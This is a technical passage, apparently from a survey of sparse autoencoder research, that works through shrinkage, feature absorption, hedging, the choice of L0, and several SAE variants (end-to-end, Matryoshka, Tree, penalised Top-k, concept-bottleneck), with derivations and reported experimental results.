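Suppose an activation contains one feature with strength *x*, and a latent already points in exactly the right direction. Training only has to set the latent's value *h*, and the basic SAE loss becomes

$$(x-h)^2 + \lambda h$$

The derivative with respect to *h* is −2(*x* − *h*) + λ, which is zero when *h* = *x* − λ/2. With *x* = 1 and λ = 0.4, the best value of *h* is 0.8. Setting *h* to 1 would reconstruct *x* perfectly, but lowering it to 0.8 reduces the penalty by 0.08 and adds only 0.04 in squared error.

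This is shrinkage, and it makes ablation incomplete. Setting the latent to zero while keeping the error term subtracts 0.8, so a fifth of the feature stays in the activation. If later layers need only a trace of the feature, the model's behaviour may not change. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the feature. Directional ablation would also remove the remaining fifth.

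The shortfall of λ/2 is the same at every strength, so weak features lose proportionally more. At λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 0.5 gets a value of 0.3, a loss of 40%. A feature weaker than 0.2 never activates its latent, as *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* also derives. The whole feature is then in the error term, which no label describes.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, trace shrinkage to the encoder's double role. The encoder detects which latents should be active, which requires a sparsity penalty, and it also estimates how active they should be, which the penalty only distorts. A Gated SAE calculates the two separately:

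$$f_i = \mathbb{1}[g_i(x) > 0]\cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(m_i(x))$$

The gate $g_i$ switches the latent on or off, $m_i$ sets its value, and the penalty applies only to the gate. Because a step function has no useful gradient, Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalise the gate's values before the step. They also train those values to reconstruct the input well on their own, using a frozen copy of the decoder so that this extra loss term cannot distort the latents' directions. When the gate and the value share most of their weights, as in their design, a Gated SAE is equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE. TopK and BatchTopK avoid shrinkage more simply because they have no magnitude penalty.

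Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured shrinkage by finding the number γ that minimizes the squared error when an SAE's reconstructions are divided by it. In the example above, γ is 0.8. In a one-layer language model, γ was below 1 for ordinary SAEs and fell as λ rose, while for Gated SAEs it stayed close to 1.

The same researchers also tried correcting the latents' values after training. They froze the directions of an ordinary SAE and trained only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed little of the gap in loss recovered between ordinary and Gated SAEs. Most of the gap therefore came from worse encoder and decoder directions, which suggests that a magnitude penalty affects what the latents represent as well as how strongly they activate.

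### Feature absorption

Some features imply others. The word "short" starts with S, so a feature for that word (the child) always occurs with a feature for words that start with S (the parent). Suppose the parent has direction *u* and the child has direction *v*, where *u* and *v* are perpendicular and have length one. The activation on the token "short" is then *u* + *v*.

With a separate latent for each feature, both latents would have the value 1 on this token, giving an L0 of 2 and a total activation (L1) of 2. A single merged latent with the direction (*u* + *v*)/√2 and the value √2 produces the same reconstruction, with an L0 of 1 and a total activation of 1.41. The squared error is the same in both cases, so the merged latent has the lower loss because its sparsity penalty is smaller. This remains true after allowing for shrinkage. At λ = 0.4, the lowest possible loss on this token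 is 0.72 with separate latents and 0.53 with the merged latent.

The SAE still needs a parent latent for all the other words that start with S. But if that latent were also active on "short", the reconstruction would contain the parent twice, so training makes it inactive there. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) called this effect "feature absorption". The parent latent learns to respond to *u* − *v*, so its activation is 1 when the parent occurs alone and 0 when the child is also present.

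Ablating the "starts with S" latent on "short" does nothing because it is already zero there. The parent feature is still present at full strength, and the model may well be using it. Ablating the merged latent removes both the first letter and the rest of the word's representation, and steering with it adds both.

Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the loss gradually, so training can reach it in small steps. Let δ be the share of the parent that the child latent has taken over, from 0 to 1. Reconstruction is perfect at every δ, while the sparsity penalty falls steadily. Their merged direction is longer than one unit, which exaggerates the saving. With directions of fixed length, the total activation on a child token is

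$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

This still falls all the way from 2 to 1.41.

They then trained SAEs with four latents on artificial activations with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature (the child) could occur only alongside another (the parent), the parent's latent did not activate whenever the child was present, and the direction of the child's latent became the sum of the two features' directions. The two unrelated features were unaffected.

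Absorption can be partial, with the parent latent still active at a reduced value when the child feature is present. When the researchers let the parent's strength vary, its latent had a value of 0.22 on a child token where the parent's true strength was 1, and zero where the true strength was 0.75. When 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent, the parent latent's value on shared tokens was 0.67. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* also reports that absorption can occur without perfect co-occurrence, depending on the strength of the sparsity penalty. Partial absorption is harder to notice because the latent is still active where its label implies it should be, but ablating the latent removes only part of the feature.

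The "short" example comes from an SAE trained on a real language model, Gemma 2 2B. One of its latents is active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word is active instead. Chanin and colleagues prompted the model to name the first letter of "short" and ablated each active latent in turn. Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. They then removed from its direction the part that a linear classifier uses to detect an initial S. Ablating what was left had no significant effect, so the "short" latent contained the first-letter information that the model used.

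They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the parent latent does not activate at all and one other latent clearly dominates. In a related test, they tried to change the letter the model named by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. This worked completely on some tokens and had no effect on others. Absorption could explain the difference if it affects only some words, but they did not test that explanation.

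### Feature hedging

Absorption requires a latent for each feature. An SAE with fewer latents than the model has features has the opposite problem, in which a latent for one feature picks up part of a related feature that has no latent of its own. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging.

Suppose feature A has a latent and feature B does not. The best amount of B to put in the decoder's constant offset is B's average when A is absent. When A's latent is active, the squared error is lowest if its direction also contains B in the amount

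$$P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)$$

The amount of B mixed into A's latent equals how often B occurs when A is present minus how often it occurs when A is absent. If B is a child of A, meaning it occurs only with A, and it occurs on 20% of A's tokens, the difference is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2. Including that much of B in the latent lowers the average squared error on A's tokens from 0.20 to 0.16. If the features are independent, the difference is zero and the latent contains none of B. If B is rarer when A is present, the difference is negative and the latent subtracts some of B.

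Chanin and colleagues' experiments with one latent and two features agree closely with this. When the features were independent, the latent matched A, and the offset contained B at a strength of 0.2, equal to B's frequency. When B was a child of A, the latent's component of B was about a quarter as large as its component of A. When the features were negatively correlated, the component of B was negative.

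Ablating a hedged latent has side effects even on tokens where B is absent. If the latent's direction is A + 0.2B and only A is present, subtracting the latent's contribution removes A but leaves an activation of −0.2B, which pushes the model away from B.

Hedging comes from the reconstruction term of the loss, so a weaker sparsity penalty does not remove it. A strong enough penalty did prevent hedging between positively correlated features that could each occur alone, because mixing some of the other feature into a latent made the latent active slightly more often. The penalty did not prevent hedging between parent and child features or between negatively correlated features.

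To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents contained parts of features that now had their own latents, their directions should shift to reflect this. The directions did shift, much more in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, but to some extent even in the widest SAE tested, which had 65,536. In one case, they added a single latent, which came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most represented "rel", the HTML attribute used in such links.

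Widening an SAE reduces hedging but tends to increase absorption. Nested dictionaries reduce absorption but increase hedging. Their first few latents must reconstruct the input on their own, so a parent latent that stays silent on its child's tokens leaves a large error. This discourages absorption, but those first latents act as a very narrow SAE, which increases hedging. Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so the two can partly cancel. In an artificial example with one parent and three children, giving the inner dictionary's loss a weight of 0.25 produced nearly perfect latents. Chanin and colleagues also show that a single weight cannot always balance every group of features, though a moderate weight improved several scores in real SAEs.

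| Change to the SAE | Shrinkage | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated SAE or JumpReLU | Largely removes it | Still occurs | Still occurs |
| TopK or BatchTopK | Removes its cause | Still occurs | Still occurs |
| Nested dictionaries | No direct effect | Reduces it | Makes it worse |
| More latents | No direct effect | Makes it worse | Reduces it |

Absorption persists with the methods in the first two rows because they change how an SAE limits active latents but still favor using one latent in place of two. Chanin and colleagues observed absorption in both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs. Absorption in Gated SAEs is an inference from their loss and their equivalence to JumpReLU SAEs.

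### Experiments with the wrong L0

An SAE with enough latents for every feature can still mix features together if too few latents are allowed to be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied this in *Sparse but Wrong*, using artificial data with a known true L0, the average number of features present at once.

Their smallest example had five perpendicular features, each present 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each acquired a component of the first. When the correlation was negative, these components were negative too. They suggest that a latent for French poetry could similarly acquire a negative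 component of a Harry Potter feature.

A larger experiment used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, it learned many correctly but mixed others, and with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture. The researchers also built an SAE from the true features and limited it to five active latents. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the same L0. Ranking the two by reconstruction at equal L0, as many papers do, would therefore favor the mixed SAE over the correct one.

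The mixed SAE has lower reconstruction error because the correct one cannot reduce the error from features it has to leave out. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give an example with two features of strength 1 and one active latent. The first feature occurs alone 40% of the time, both occur together 40% of the time, and neither occurs in the remaining 20%. A latent for the first feature alone misses the second whenever both are present, for an expected error of 0.4. A latent that combines the two features in a ratio of 3 to 2 makes small errors in both cases, but its expected error is only 0.154. Absorption would do better still in this example because the second feature never occurs alone. With one latent for the first feature and another for the pair, the SAE would reconstruct everything using a single active latent.

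They also prove in general that the correct latents are not even a local minimum of the loss when some inputs contain more features than the SAE may use. Suppose latent *i* is active while feature *j* is present but left out. Tilting latent *i* towards feature *j* by a small amount ε reduces the error on such inputs in proportion to ε, but adds error on all other inputs only in proportion to ε². A small enough tilt therefore lowers the overall loss.

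The proof explains only some of the experimental results. It assumes an SAE without offsets and predicts positive mixing between any two features that compete in this way, but in the experiments uncorrelated features did not mix and negatively correlated features mixed negatively. This is expected if the SAE's offset already accounts for each feature's average, as in the hedging calculation.

Whether training approaches the true L0 from above or below also matters. An SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and moved gradually down to 11 still learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 and moved up to 11 kept many incorrect latents.

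In a real model the true L0 is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect test. If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their directions become more alike. The test is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}}\sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

Here *n* is the number of latents and $d_i$ is the direction of latent *i*. If two otherwise perpendicular latents each contain a shared feature with weight 0.3, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.09. In the 50-feature experiment, the average was lowest at the true L0.

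The measure was less precise on real SAEs. It had a clear minimum in a layer of Llama 3.2 1B but was nearly flat over a wide range in one layer of Gemma 2 2B. In both, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents to detect labelled concepts also did best at an L0 of around 200. Most public SAEs with a listed L0 are below 100, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider too low. They recommend using the measure alongside other tests, mainly to rule out L0 values that are clearly wrong. The measure also depends on the target model's features being close to perpendicular on average. If related features, such as those for different animals, have similar directions, the SAE that scores lowest on the measure may not be the most accurate.

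Other evidence from Gemma 2 2B favours a lower L0. In *A is for Absorption*, the latents that best identified a word's first letter came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25–50 in the earlier layers and 50–100 in the later ones. The best L0 also differed between letters, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0. That test scored single latents, whereas a classifier that combines several can compensate when a concept is split among them. Still, the results make it doubtful that one L0 is right for every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso themselves suspect that, at an L0 of 750, some latents in their BatchTopK SAE were active too often and others not often enough.

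They also suggest that low L0 may explain some of the disappointing results of steering with SAEs. Adding a mixed latent's direction could make the model represent a token as a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish at once. It could also add the negative of a feature, which may not correspond to any concept. This is plausible, but they did not test it by steering.

### The argument that the trade-off is an illusion

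Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that if the target model's features are sparse, there is a correct number of active latents, and an SAE that uses it can be both readable and accurate. On this view, an apparent trade-off between the two is a sign that the constraint is wrong. Researchers usually, by contrast, plot reconstruction error against L0 and treat each point on the curve as a legitimate choice, with more readable SAEs at one end and more accurate ones at the other. In the 50-feature experiment, the constraint did no harm at an L0 of 11, but lowering L0 to 5 made the reconstruction worse and the latents less readable.

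A better-designed constraint can reduce the loss of faithfulness. On the same artificial data, JumpReLU SAEs settled near the true L0 over a wide range of penalty strengths. In real models, Gated SAEs often needed only half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs for the same loss recovered. Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked raters to score 342 latents from 0 (not interpretable) to 2 (interpretable) without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. Latents from Gated SAEs scored 0.13 higher on average (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26), so there was no sign that better reconstruction had made them harder to read.

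Even with sparse features and the right L0, a constraint can reduce faithfulness if it takes the wrong form. A magnitude penalty shrinks activations at any strength above zero, even when the latents' directions are perfect. Ordinary TopK allows the same number of latents on every token. If that number equals the average number of features per token, many tokens will contain more features than TopK allows, which creates the pressure to mix features that the proof describes. BatchTopK can avoid this by giving more latents to tokens with more features.

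Parent and child features are harder to deal with. With enough active latents, solutions with and without absorption can both reconstruct the input perfectly, so the training objective of a BatchTopK SAE with the correct L0 favors neither. *A is for Absorption* reports absorption in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 artificial features. However, that SAE could use an average of only 2 latents per input, while the stated frequencies imply an average of 2.14 features. Its L0 was therefore slightly too low, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen at the correct value.

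Real SAEs also probably have fewer latents than there are features to learn. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on their 50-feature data. The best L0 fell to about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features were present on average. At that L0 the latents mixed features less, but they still contained parts of the features that had no latent of their own.

If the right L0 for a layer is about 200, each latent may be easier to understand, but a full account of one token in that layer involves about 200 of them. Sparsity was originally appealing largely because it gave people a short list. A researcher who insists on a list of 20 still gives something up, even if the cause is the complexity of the activation rather than a badly chosen penalty.

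The argument is strongest against two common practices, assuming that a lower L0 always makes latents more readable and ranking SAEs by reconstruction at equal L0. It gives much less reason to think that a constraint could make a real language model's features more readable without making them less faithful.

### What artificial data cannot show

In these experiments, the researchers define each feature as a fixed direction, usually perpendicular to the others, and create activations by adding up the features that are present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated some tests with overlapping directions and saw the same pattern with more noise, but they did not test features that a single direction cannot represent. Engels and colleagues have found such features in language models, including some arranged in circles. An activation that is not a sum of a few directions may have no true L0.

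Artificial data are better at showing that a method can fail than at showing how often it does. If an SAE can't recover five perpendicular features with simple correlations, we have little reason to expect it to do better on a language model under the same constraint. But the amount of shrinkage, absorption or hedging depends on the strengths, frequencies and correlations of the features, which nobody knows for a real model. Synthetic data sets such as SynthSAEBench can help researchers check whether their benchmarks reward correct latents, but they have the same limitation.

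Success on artificial data is also hard to confirm in a real model. A good score after fixing L0 would be weak evidence that the SAE had found the model's features. In work by Korznikov and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained SAEs on several evaluations.

The artificial activations in these experiments do not feed into any later layers, so the experiments can detect that a latent points in the wrong direction but not how much that error would affect a language model's behaviour. Two models could produce the same activations and use them differently, so analysing the activations alone can't determine what an intervention will do.

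## Training runs that change one constraint at a time

In a real model, researchers have no list of true features to compare latents with. But they can train two SAEs on the same activations with only one constraint changed, then compare readability, fidelity and the results of interventions. This is the most direct way to find out what a constraint makes worse. Most of these studies report readability and fidelity, but few intervene on the latents, and their results often depend on what the researchers kept equal.

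### Training on the target model's outputs

The basic SAE loss takes no account of how the target model uses an activation. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced its squared error with the KL divergence between the target model's predictions with and without the reconstruction:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \sum_i f_i$$

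Here $y$ is the original predictions, $\hat{y}$ is the predictions with the reconstruction in place, and φ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The target model's weights stay fixed. Braun and colleagues call this end-to-end training.

An SAE trained this way could produce the right predictions by the wrong route. Later layers might turn an activation quite unlike the original into the same output, using a transformation that the target model normally uses for something else. Braun and colleagues therefore also tried a version that adds the squared error at all later layers:

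$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \sum_i f_i + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert^2$$

The SAE sits at layer *l* of *L*. $a^{(k)}$ is the activation at layer *k* without the reconstruction, and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ is the activation with it. The loss still has no term for the error at layer *l*, so the SAE can drop parts of the activation that later layers don't use.

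They trained all three kinds on GPT-2 small, with 46,080 latents and about 410 million tokens of text. At equal L0, both end-to-end versions raised the prediction loss by less than 45% as much as the ordinary SAE did. For a closer look, they picked three SAEs from layer 6 with similar effects on the loss:

| | Ordinary | End-to-end | End-to-end plus later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 69.4 | 27.5 | 36.8 |
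| Latents in use | 26,000 | 22,000 | 15,000 |
| Increase in prediction loss | 0.145 | 0.144 | 0.125 |
| Length of reconstruction relative to original | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.56 |

The ordinary SAE needed about twice as many active latents as the end-to-end SAE to preserve the predictions equally well, but it reconstructed the activations much better. The end-to-end SAE's reconstructed vectors were too short, which does limited harm because GPT-2 rescales activations before each layer uses them, but their directions were also less accurate. At later layers, the activations stayed far from the originals with the plain end-to-end SAE. With the extra term, they were about as close as with the ordinary SAE.

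The short reconstructions would make ablation incomplete, as shrinkage does, but more severely. If a latent contributed only 0.31 of its feature's strength, ablating it would leave the other 0.69 in place, even in an SAE that scores very well on functional faithfulness.

Plain end-to-end training also produced quite different latents when Braun and colleagues changed the random seed, whereas the other two methods produced similar ones each time. Many different sets of latents can apparently give the same predictions, so matching the predictions does not identify the set the target model uses. The error term at later layers rules out many of these sets.

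Braun and colleagues measured readability by having GPT-4 Turbo describe about 200 latents from each SAE and GPT-3.5 Turbo predict from the descriptions how active the latents would be. They compared the ordinary SAE with the end-to-end version that includes later layers. When the two had a similar number of active latents per token (L0), their scores did not differ significantly in any of the three layers tested. At similar prediction loss, the end-to-end latents scored 0.08 higher in layer 2 and 0.10 higher in layer 6, with no significant difference in layer 10. However, the end-to-end SAE in the layer 6 comparison had 37 active latents per token and the ordinary SAE had 69, so the higher score there may come simply from the lower L0.

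They did not steer with individual latents, but they disrupted the high-variance direction for which the ordinary SAE had learned 593 latents. The resulting KL divergence was only 0.01, the lowest among the 30 highest-variance directions. This supports their view that ordinary SAEs describe patterns in the data that matter little to the model, but it does not show that the end-to-end latents are better for steering.

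### Later tests of end-to-end training

Later results on handles were less favourable. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, using squared error alone, a combination of KL divergence and squared error throughout, or squared error followed by a short period of the combined loss. The combined loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big)$$

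For each batch, training resets α to the squared error divided by the KL divergence, so both terms contribute equally to the loss. Otherwise, one term could be 50 to 1,000 times as large as the other.

The fine-tuning covered the last 25 million of 500 million tokens and generally removed 20–50% of the extra prediction loss caused by the reconstruction. It matched or beat full end-to-end training at an L0 of 40, 80 and 160, but did worse at 20. At 160, training on squared error alone did about as well as full end-to-end training. The large advantage of end-to-end training that Braun and colleagues found on GPT-2 small therefore doesn't hold at every level of sparsity.

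Much of the error that fine-tuning removes seems simple. Karvonen got more than half of the improvement by adding a rank-2 correction, which can change each of the SAE's weight matrices along only two directions. Other small corrections also worked, but combining them with fine-tuning added little. Ordinary training may therefore find mostly usable latents but make a systematic mistake in how it combines them.

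Full end-to-end SAEs had prediction losses similar to the others' but did notably worse on several SAEBench tests, including feature absorption and RAVEL, which is the most relevant of these to interventions. An SAE can thus preserve the target model's outputs well overall while its latents give poorer control over individual facts.

Karvonen suspects that the order of the training data contributed. Ordinary SAEs usually train on shuffled activations, but end-to-end training has to process whole passages, so each batch contains many related tokens. However, the squared-error SAEs in this comparison used the same text in the same order, so the lack of shuffling can't explain the gap by itself. Karvonen also suggests that end-to-end latents may be closer to what the model computes, and that the benchmarks may reward neater concepts than the model uses. The low RAVEL scores are some evidence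 against this, since RAVEL runs the target model. But RAVEL also relies on the assumption that facts such as a city's country and language should be separable.

Short fine-tuning of ReLU SAEs improved RAVEL scores and the detection of labelled concepts by single latents, but worsened spurious correlation removal. With TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller, and RAVEL scores got worse. ReLU SAEs suffer from shrinkage and start with larger reconstruction errors, so they may have had more room to improve.

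*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead adjusts the language model to work better with a fixed SAE. This also reduces the prediction loss, but the SAE then describes the adjusted model, which may not compute things in quite the same way as the original.

### Nested and tree-structured SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs, introduced by Bart Bussmann and colleagues, impose a hierarchy through the reconstruction loss. The SAE has to reconstruct each activation several times, using a longer initial part of its list of latents each time:

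$$\sum_{m \in M}\Big\lVert x - b_d - \sum_{i \le m} f_i\, d_i \Big\rVert^2$$

The set *M* contains the chosen lengths, such as the first 2,000 latents, the first 8,000 and all 24,000. In the earlier example, the token "short" had the activation *u* + *v*, where *u* represents an initial S and *v* the rest of the word. Suppose the parent latent for *u* is in the shorter list and the child latent is only in the full one. If both latents are active, the shorter list misses *v*, for a squared error of 1, and the full list misses nothing. If the child latent absorbs *u* and the parent is inactive, the full list still reconstructs everything, but the shorter list misses both parts, for an error of 2, so the extra term penalizes absorption.

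Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) report in *Tree SAE* that a Matryoshka SAE recovered the parent and child features in an artificial data set without absorption. But a Matryoshka SAE does not record which latents belong together. Researchers usually look for pairs in which the supposed parent is active whenever the child is. This can be misleading, because a latent that is active on 20% of all tokens will look like the parent of many unrelated ones. In one SAE that Cao and colleagues examined, a latent for times and days appeared to be the parent of a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" because it was weakly active on those words.

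A Tree SAE assigns each child to a parent during training and allows the child to activate only if its parent does:

$$f_i^* = \begin{cases} f_i & \text{if the parent of } i \text{ is active} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model also has to reconstruct the activation from the top level alone, then from the top two levels, and so on, much like a Matryoshka SAE. Training periodically moves child features that have stopped activating to parents with more remaining error.

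Cao and colleagues compared Top-k, Matryoshka and Tree SAEs with about 24,000 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, at L0 values from 32 to 80. The Matryoshka and Tree SAEs, which are hierarchical, had much less absorption than the Top-k SAE. These two had about equally readable latents, and the Top-k SAE's latents were only slightly less readable, mainly at an L0 of 80. The Tree SAE reconstructed activations best.

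The extra restriction improved reconstruction, probably because the gate also makes the encoder more capable. A child latent for "Monday" only has to distinguish Monday from the other tokens on which its parent is active, rather than from everything else in the language. The two SAEs therefore differ in their kind of encoder as well as in whether they have a hierarchy.

The Matching Pursuit SAE, another hierarchical design in the same experiments, gave the best reconstructions but had the least readable latents. It also had more absorption than the Top-k SAE. These results are a clear case of fidelity and readability moving in opposite directions, even though the SAE's L0 did not exactly match the others because Cao and colleagues let it use a variable number of latents per token.

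To test the hierarchies, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 parent latents from each SAE and trained a classifier to find the direction that best represents each child's concept. A pair passed if the parent and the child were both among the five latents most similar to that direction. Far more pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in the other SAEs, though some assigned pairs still failed. Tree SAEs also had more dead latents (latents that never activate).

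This test covers directions but not behaviour, and the experiments did not include steering or ablation. Because the gate prevents a child from activating unless its parent does, training may favour giving the parent a small value wherever the child is useful, even if the parent's label doesn't apply. Ablating a latent for days of the week might then slightly change the activation on the word "Republican". Steering or ablation experiments could test whether this happens.

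### Extra sparsity penalties for Top-k SAEs

Top-k SAEs normally have no sparsity penalty, but Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, tried two that act before the SAE selects its *k* largest latents. One is the sum of the values that the SAE is about to discard:

$$R_1 = \sum_{i \notin S} a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the value of latent *i* before selection, and *S* is the set of selected latents. The other covers all the values and divides their sum by the length of the vector they form:

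$$R_2 = \frac{\sum_i a_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}}$$

Suppose *k* is 2 and the values are 5, 4, 3 and 1. The discarded values, 3 and 1, give $R_1 = 4$, and $R_2$ is 13/√51, or 1.82. The square of $R_2$, 3.3, is a rough count of the latents that matter. If the last two values fall to zero, $R_1$ becomes 0 and the square of $R_2$ becomes 2.0. Multiplying every value by the same number leaves $R_2$ unchanged, so the SAE can't reduce it by shrinking them all equally. Both penalties apply only to latents that the SAE selects for at least one image in the batch, because they would otherwise push unused latents towards never activating.

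The first penalty has no direct effect on reconstruction because the discarded values never reach the decoder. It can still make a latent more selective. For example, a latent for dogs that is nearly selected on pictures of wolves and foxes will respond less to them after training.

Jacquier and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on three image models and two sets of images, with *k* set to 32, 64 or 128. This gave 18 matched comparisons for each penalty, with results averaged over three random seeds. They measured readability mainly with a monosemanticity score, which is higher when the images that most strongly activate a latent resemble one another. These are some of the results on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, with *k* = 32:

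| Image model | Measure | No penalty | First penalty | Second penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Variance explained | 0.775 | 0.774 | 0.777 |
| CLIP | Monosemanticity | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
| SigLIP2 | Variance explained | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.775 |
| SigLIP2 | Monosemanticity | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.586 |
| ViT | Variance explained | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.800 |
| ViT | Monosemanticity | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.414 |

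The first penalty raised monosemanticity in all 18 comparisons and never reduced variance explained by more than 0.001. The second had a smaller effect on monosemanticity but raised variance explained every time. In a separate check with no penalty, an average of 24% of the images that activated a ViT latent belonged to its most common category. The first penalty raised this average to 38%.

For each comparison, the researchers chose the penalty strength that most increased monosemanticity on validation data while keeping reconstruction about as good as before. The resulting gain in readability is probably not a fluke of selection, since it held on test images and over a broad range of strengths. But because near-equal reconstruction was a condition of the search, it shows only that some penalty strength has a negligible effect on reconstruction, not that such penalties are harmless in general.

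The first penalty improves monosemanticity at each *k*, but the usual trade-off between a short list of features and an accurate one remains. On CLIP and ImageNet, raising *k* from 32 to 128 without a penalty increased variance explained from 0.775 to 0.873 and reduced monosemanticity from 0.498 to 0.424. With the first penalty, monosemanticity fell from 0.526 to 0.444.

None of the evaluations steers a model or ablates a latent. This omission matters because $R_1$ changes which inputs a latent responds to, and a latent can become more selective without gaining any influence over the model.

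### Pruning and supervised concepts

In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (CVPR 2026), Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues measured steering as well as readability. They began with a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 latents, trained on the image encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. An automatic tool labeled each latent with a concept and scored its readability by how closely the latent's activity followed that concept across many images. To score steering, they showed LLaVA a blank white image, set one latent to a high value and asked for a one-word description. The score was the similarity in meaning between the answer and the latent's label.

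Only 19% of latents scored above average on both readability and steering. Another 20% did so only on readability, 25% only on steering, and 36% on neither. More readable latents were only slightly more likely to steer well, with 49% steering better than average compared with 41% of the less readable ones.

Their method adds the two scores for each latent, keeps the best 30,000 latents and deletes the rest. It then trains about 2,200 new latents, each for a concept that the user wants and the remaining SAE lacks. The new latents have three objectives:

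- to restore the reconstruction quality lost in pruning
- to activate in proportion to how strongly a separate image classifier detects their concept
- to leave that concept detectable in the reconstructed activation, as a stand-in for steering.

The paper reports average gains of 32.1% in readability and 14.5% in steering across three systems. The steering average appears to contain an arithmetic error. One system's two steering scores rose by 7.3% and 6.8%, but the paper gives their average as 14.0%, which is about their sum. With the correct average of 7.0%, the overall steering gain is 12.2%. The gains also vary widely between systems, from 27.5% for the main LLaVA model to 2.1% for an image generator.

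Most of the gain comes from deleting the latents with low scores:

| Latents in the main LLaVA model | Readability | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| All latents in the original SAE | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Deleted latents | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Kept latents | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| New concept latents | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Full new model | 0.244 | 0.261 |

The kept latents are unchanged from the original SAE, so pruning doesn't make any of them easier to read or better at steering. Their average is higher because the researchers chose them using the same kinds of score that they later used to judge the result. Pruning accounts for all of the gain in steering, and the new latents slightly lower the average. Pruning may still be useful to someone who wants a list of latents that work as controls.

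The supervised training seems to help on its own. The appendix to an earlier version, *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), reports a model made only of concept latents, with no SAE or pruning. It scored 0.308 for readability and 0.238 for steering, both well above the original SAE's scores.

The new model lost little fidelity. When CLIP's activations were replaced with reconstructions from the original SAE, ImageNet classification accuracy was 74.07%, compared with 73.78% for the new model. When the researchers pruned by steering score alone, the steering score rose to 0.288 but accuracy fell to 70.99%. The less readable latents also contribute more to reconstruction. Removing a latent that scored badly on both measures increased the error about 11 times as much, on average, as removing one that was readable but steered poorly. An SAE that kept only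 its clearest latents would therefore lose a large part of the activation, and in this model the new concept latents had to compensate for that loss.

The same appendix compares the original Matryoshka SAE with a Top-k SAE. The Top-k SAE was slightly more readable (0.162 compared with 0.154) and steered better (0.228 compared with 0.198), which suggests that nesting made the latents less effective for steering. However, 81% of the Top-k SAE's latents never activated, compared with almost none of the Matryoshka SAE's. If the averages leave out dead latents, they cover about 12,600 latents for the Top-k SAE and more than 65,000 for the Matryoshka SAE, and the larger set may include many weak latents that the Top-k SAE never learned.

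Steering scores also depend on the model that receives the edit. For 1,329 concepts tested in both LLaVA and the image generator, the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.06. The two systems use different CLIP encoders and layers, so the comparison does not test identical latents, but it gives little reason to expect that a good control in one system will also work in another.

### Constraints on geometry and computation

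When two latents have similar directions, steering with one also adds some of the other. If the cosine similarity is 0.3, adding 10 units of the first adds 3 units along the second. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tried to reduce this by penalising overlap between directions:

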